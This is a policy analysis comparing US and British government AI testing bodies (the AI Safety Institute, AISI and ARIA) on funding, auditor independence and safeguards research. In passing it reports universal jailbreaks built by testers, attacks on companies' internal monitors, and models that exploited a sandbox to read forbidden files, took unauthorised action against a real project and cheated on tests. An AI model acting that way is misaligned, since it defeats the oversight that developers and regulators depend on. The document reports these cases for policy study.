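The weakness of auditing is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one auditor has a 60% chance of catching. If somebody else assigns one auditor, that auditor misses the flaw 40% of the time. If the company can quietly hire three auditors and publish only the most favourable report, it gets a report that misses the flaw 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), assuming the auditors work independently. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors,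 collect fees from companies and decide who audits whom.

That arrangement would remove much of the company's influence, but it wouldn't give auditors security clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, says auditors can't replace government reviews because they lack clearances and capacity, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Institute for Security and Technology also doubts that a new auditing industry is worth building for about five frontier developers, since a government team might be faster and more independent. An audit can also have no effect if the developer is free to ignore it. The Great American AI Act would have required developers to have an auditor licensed through a system run by the AI Safety Institute, but it wouldn't have required them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

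Dividing the work between auditors and the Institute would answer some of these objections. Auditors could do the routine testing, which needs many people but no secret information. The Institute could write the methods, repeat a sample of the audits, and keep the tests on weapons and serious hacking for staff with security clearances.

### How regulation would affect access to models

Regulatory power could give researchers access that companies don't volunteer. The Institute has no right to see companies' logs of attacks on their agents, or to examine a model that a developer uses only internally. A law could grant both rights, and could also stop a developer that dislikes a finding from ending its cooperation before the next test.

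But the 2025 tests were productive in large part because the testers got help that a law could not easily compel, such as Anthropic's explanations of how its safeguards worked. If those testers could block a release, the company's lawyers would want to review such explanations first.

Suppose a company knows of a flaw that would delay its model at a cost of $50 million, and thinks the regulator has a 20% chance of finding the flaw unaided. Reporting it costs $50 million. Staying silent costs, on average, $10 million plus a fifth of any fine for concealment. If the company considers only money, it will report the flaw only if the fine is above $200 million. If the regulator's chance of finding the flaw rises to 50%, a fine of just over $50 million is enough. Better testers therefore reduce the fine needed to get companies to report flaws, which is another reason to fund the Institute before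 giving it powers.

American aviation protects candour by separating reporting from enforcement. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. Congress could similarly keep the Institute as a research partner and give another Commerce Department office the power to block models, with limits on what the two may share. The SAFE AI Act would instead let the Institute set binding limits on the developers whose models it studies. Separating the roles also carries a risk, because the Institute might learn of a serious danger and be unable to pass it on, so the law would need an exception for emergencies.

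The choice of agency could also affect how much outside researchers learn. A civilian office could share its methods and results with them, as the Institute did until June 2026. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would see every covered model before release, but university researchers might learn nothing from its reviews.

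## Comparison with Britain's AI Security Institute and ARIA

Britain has a rough counterpart to each American body. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, as the US Institute does. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modelled partly on DARPA, pays outside teams for high-risk research. AISI has dealt with the same companies and many of the same models as the US Institute, so its record gives some idea of what a testing office can do with more money and steadier political support.

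### AISI's money, staff and access

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023, the same month the Biden administration established the US Institute. The two offices' budgets have since diverged. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, AISI has about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year, nearly six times the US Institute's $15 million for 2026. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced without a timetable. Spread over three years, that increase alone would come to more than three times the US Institute's 2026 budget each year.

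| | AISI | US Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $88 million, before the October increase | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Power over developers | None | None |
| Assessments of named models | Still publishing in autumn 2026 | Stopped publishing in June 2026 |

AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies to work there. AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The White House forced Collin Burns out after four days over his past at Anthropic. A financial stake is easier to resolve than past employment,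 but Britain removed the conflict without losing Hogarth's expertise.

AISI has a large budget for testers and computing, but like the US Institute, it can test models only if companies agree to provide them. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models, and they can refuse a test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

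### What AISI publishes

AISI posted about 40 articles on its website between January and late October 2026. Some report tests of particular models, and others announce publicly available testing software. Several are about safeguards. AISI's researchers built an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and attacked the monitors that AI companies run internally. In October they reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

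In July 2026 AISI also published a joint evaluation with the US Institute, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. By then the White House had told the US Institute to stop publishing its own assessments, so some of its work reached the public through AISI.

A second government tester also provides a check on the first. The US Institute had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, averaged over five subjects. AISI tested only hacking and found that the model performed like closed models released four to seven months before it. Hacking was one of the model's weaker subjects in the American tests, so its gap there should have been longer than the average. One possible explanation is that the two offices set different limits on an agent's computing. AISI found that raising this limit changes an agent's measured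 ability and even how fast the frontier seems to move. Officials planning how long defenders have before a dangerous skill becomes freely available should therefore treat "eight months" as a rough figure.

The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies.

Government testing also carries risks. In July 2026 a model under test at AISI took unauthorised action against a real software project, and AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly made this possible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped the runs and began rechecking old test records and adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

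### Flaws credited in the companies' 2026 documents

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the model's April 2026 system card (safety report), has one section on hacking tests for AISI and one for the US Institute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published three months later, has four sections for AISI, on hacking, alignment, safeguards and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, but none for the US Institute. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has the same imbalance.

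The GPT-5.6 case is the most informative because OpenAI describes how hard others had already searched for jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With the best attack it found, the model at first solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

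AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported. AISI's results suggest that a government team can add something to a company's own search, even a very large one. They don't prove it, because OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the other testers found the same attacks.

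It is less clear how long the protection lasted. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, and its record supports this. It had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The New York Times reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot that spring. If AISI can also jailbreak the next model within hours, the earlier repairs have fixed particular flaws without making new ones much harder to find. But AISI could read OpenAI's exact safety rules, follow the reasoning of the AI model that enforced them, and see at once how the filters had labelled each attempt. A criminal would have none of this access and might need far longer.

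The US Institute's budget was the same in April and July, but its standing with the White House had changed, and the White House had restricted what the Institute could publish. The timing of the change between OpenAI's two cards suggests that politics did more than lack of money to push the Institute out of public view, though two cards are thin evidence and OpenAI decides what goes in them.

The Institute continued to test safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the Institute's researchers tested both Anthropic's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement may have helped Fable 5 return to the market, an influence that would not appear in a list of flaws. The Institute could not publish its tests, so readers have to rely on the account of Anthropic, which wanted its model back on sale.

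Companies don't always name the tester either. In its material on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside "partner" saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to access. The partner could have been a government office or a private firm. Because companies choose which testers to name, counting credits gives only a rough measure of which ones found the most.

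### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays for research. On July 30, 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the British government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It supports ways to keep systems following human goals as they become more capable, and to keep them transparent and open to correction. This work overlaps heavily with what DARPA calls AI control and interpretability.

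The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the coalition's first backers, including British and Canadian public bodies (ARIA among them), Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charitable funders. Together they put up more than £15 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI later added £5.6 million and Microsoft also joined, taking the total above £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced 60 grants in eight countries. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian part consists of four projects, each receiving up to $165,000 a year.

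The fund is close to AI Forge in size, which makes the two easy to compare.

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | $40 million |
| Size of a grant | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first round |
| Who can lead a project | Researchers in many countries | US citizens and permanent residents at US universities |
| Companies' contribution | Money and computing | Models and computing |
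| Grants by early December 2026 | About 60 | None announced |

Britain took less than seven months from launch to its first grants, while the United States had announced none more than sixteen months after the Action Plan. Part of the difference is that the British programme had funding when it launched, whereas the Action Plan only recommended a programme. The long delay came between that recommendation and the launch of AI Forge in June 2026. About six months had passed since that launch, so DARPA and NSF were not yet slower than AISI.

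British grants average about £450,000 ($600,000), which is less than the smallest project DARPA expected to fund. Spreading money over 60 teams lets a funder try more ideas and reach researchers new to the field, but each team can afford only two or three people for a year at the $250,000 per person assumed earlier. AISI partly makes up for this by having its own researchers advise the teams.

Company money raises a question about the fund's independence, since OpenAI supplied about a fifth of it and has a direct interest in which problems look urgent. AISI chooses the projects, and OpenAI has said its contribution does not influence the choice, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. OpenAI's £5.6 million might also count as crowding in, depending on whether the company would otherwise have given it to other safety researchers.

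The fund has no results yet. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes the grants and support but lists no findings, and the first projects were less than ten months old in early December. The government had expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. DARPA and NSF, by contrast, plan regular rounds, though neither has finished one yet.

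### ARIA's original plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer and mathematician usually known as "davidad". Dalrymple wanted to put a powerful AI system behind a gatekeeper that would let an action through only with a mathematical proof that the action was safe. The scheme had three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings behave;
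- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a proof, which a simple and trusted program can check, that the AI's output meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank (the figures are invented). In the world model, the town draws between 0.1 and 0.3 metres of water from the tank each minute, and the pump can add up to 0.5 metres. The specification requires the level to stay between 2 and 9 metres. If the level is *h* and the AI proposes to add *u*, the gatekeeper checks the worst case in each direction:

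*h* + *u* − 0.3 ≥ 2 and *h* + *u* − 0.1 ≤ 9.

At 2 metres, the pump must add at least 0.3, which it can do. At 9 metres, it may add no more than 0.1, so it can stay off. Every level in between also has a safe action, and each safe action leads to another permitted level. A tank that starts within the limits therefore stays within them, whatever the AI proposes to do with the pump.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust or even understand the AI. It can search for a proof by any method, because the checker will reject an invalid one. Many proofs are very hard to find but easy to check, so people can use a small checker to oversee a much more capable system.

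The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a main bursts and the tank loses 0.6 metres a minute, it will empty even with the pump at full power, although the proof contains no mistake. DARPA's CLARA programme has the same weakness when a neural network mistakes a school bus for a truck. *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised plan of May 2026, includes a monitor that checks whether events still fit the model, and describes systems with a backup controller. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, acknowledges that a complete written-out proof may be out of reach for a neural network that stabilises a power grid, because such a system has vastly more possible states than a water tank. Her programme therefore also supports compact mathematical certificates that an AI can learn and a checker can verify.

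### Why ARIA changed the plan

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI that could use these tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so companies would probably develop AI with the needed skills anyway. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

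ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools because companies seemed less likely to build them. Few public funders ask so directly what would happen without their money and act on the answer before spending it. The decision shows the flexibility that Azoulay and colleagues considered essential to the DARPA model. But applicants had already worked on their bids, and a team can't easily plan around a funder that may cancel a competition at the last moment.

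Ammann's second reason for the new plan matters more for AI safety. The original programme was supposed to help persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, so it has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One early idea was a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. Like DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, such work protects ordinary software and does not make AI models safer.

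The new plan builds on DARPA's HACMS programme, which showed about a decade ago that software with mathematical proofs of correctness could withstand sustained attacks by red teams, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. A British agency is reusing an American result, which supports the case for public research. The example also shows how long research can take to reach wide use. Writing the proofs took so much work that the method did not spread well to large systems, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

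ARIA plans to release its tools as open-source software and hopes that AI companies will train models on them. A proof checker is harder to fool than an ordinary test because it accepts a program only if it is correct in every case, not just those the tester tried. Training on such feedback could discourage the cheating that the US Institute found in its tests. It would also make the models better at mathematics and programming, so part of the safety programme's benefit would be more capable AI.

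In May 2026 the toolkit was unfinished. ARIA had committed all the money for tools and was still looking for projects that would use them. It accepts proposals year-round, reviews them quarterly and expects to fund only a few, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important uses to come later, from people outside it. So far ARIA has provided better evidence about how to manage research in a fast-moving field than about whether proofs can make AI safe.

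### Differences that the comparison cannot remove

AISI and the US Institute have shared findings and tested models together since 2024, so their records are not independent. A discovery credited to AISI may have started with an American idea, and both offices share credit for some of the 2025 findings. If Congress had closed the US Institute, AISI might have found fewer flaws too.

The British and US institutes differ in political support as well as money. Transformer reports that Britain's AISI informs British regulation and works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. These ties probably help with recruitment, since a job is more attractive when someone in power will read the results. A larger budget would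 not automatically give the US Institute similar ties. It is also unclear from the comparison whether higher salaries would help the US Institute more than a director who stays for several years.

Most of the leading developers are American. The US government could take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, while the British government has no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI. This may make companies more open with AISI, because they risk less by revealing their faults to an office whose government can't block the product. It also makes it easier for them to refuse to work with AISI. Even with AISI's budget, the US Institute would not be in the same position, because it would still be part of a government that can stop companies' sales.

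An unknown share of both offices' work is secret. AISI withholds some of its research by choice, and the US Institute does part of its work in classified settings and was under orders not to publish its assessments. A fairer comparison would need a list of the flaws each office reported, with the dates when it reported them and when the companies fixed them. Officials with access to both offices' files could compile this list without revealing how any of the attacks worked.
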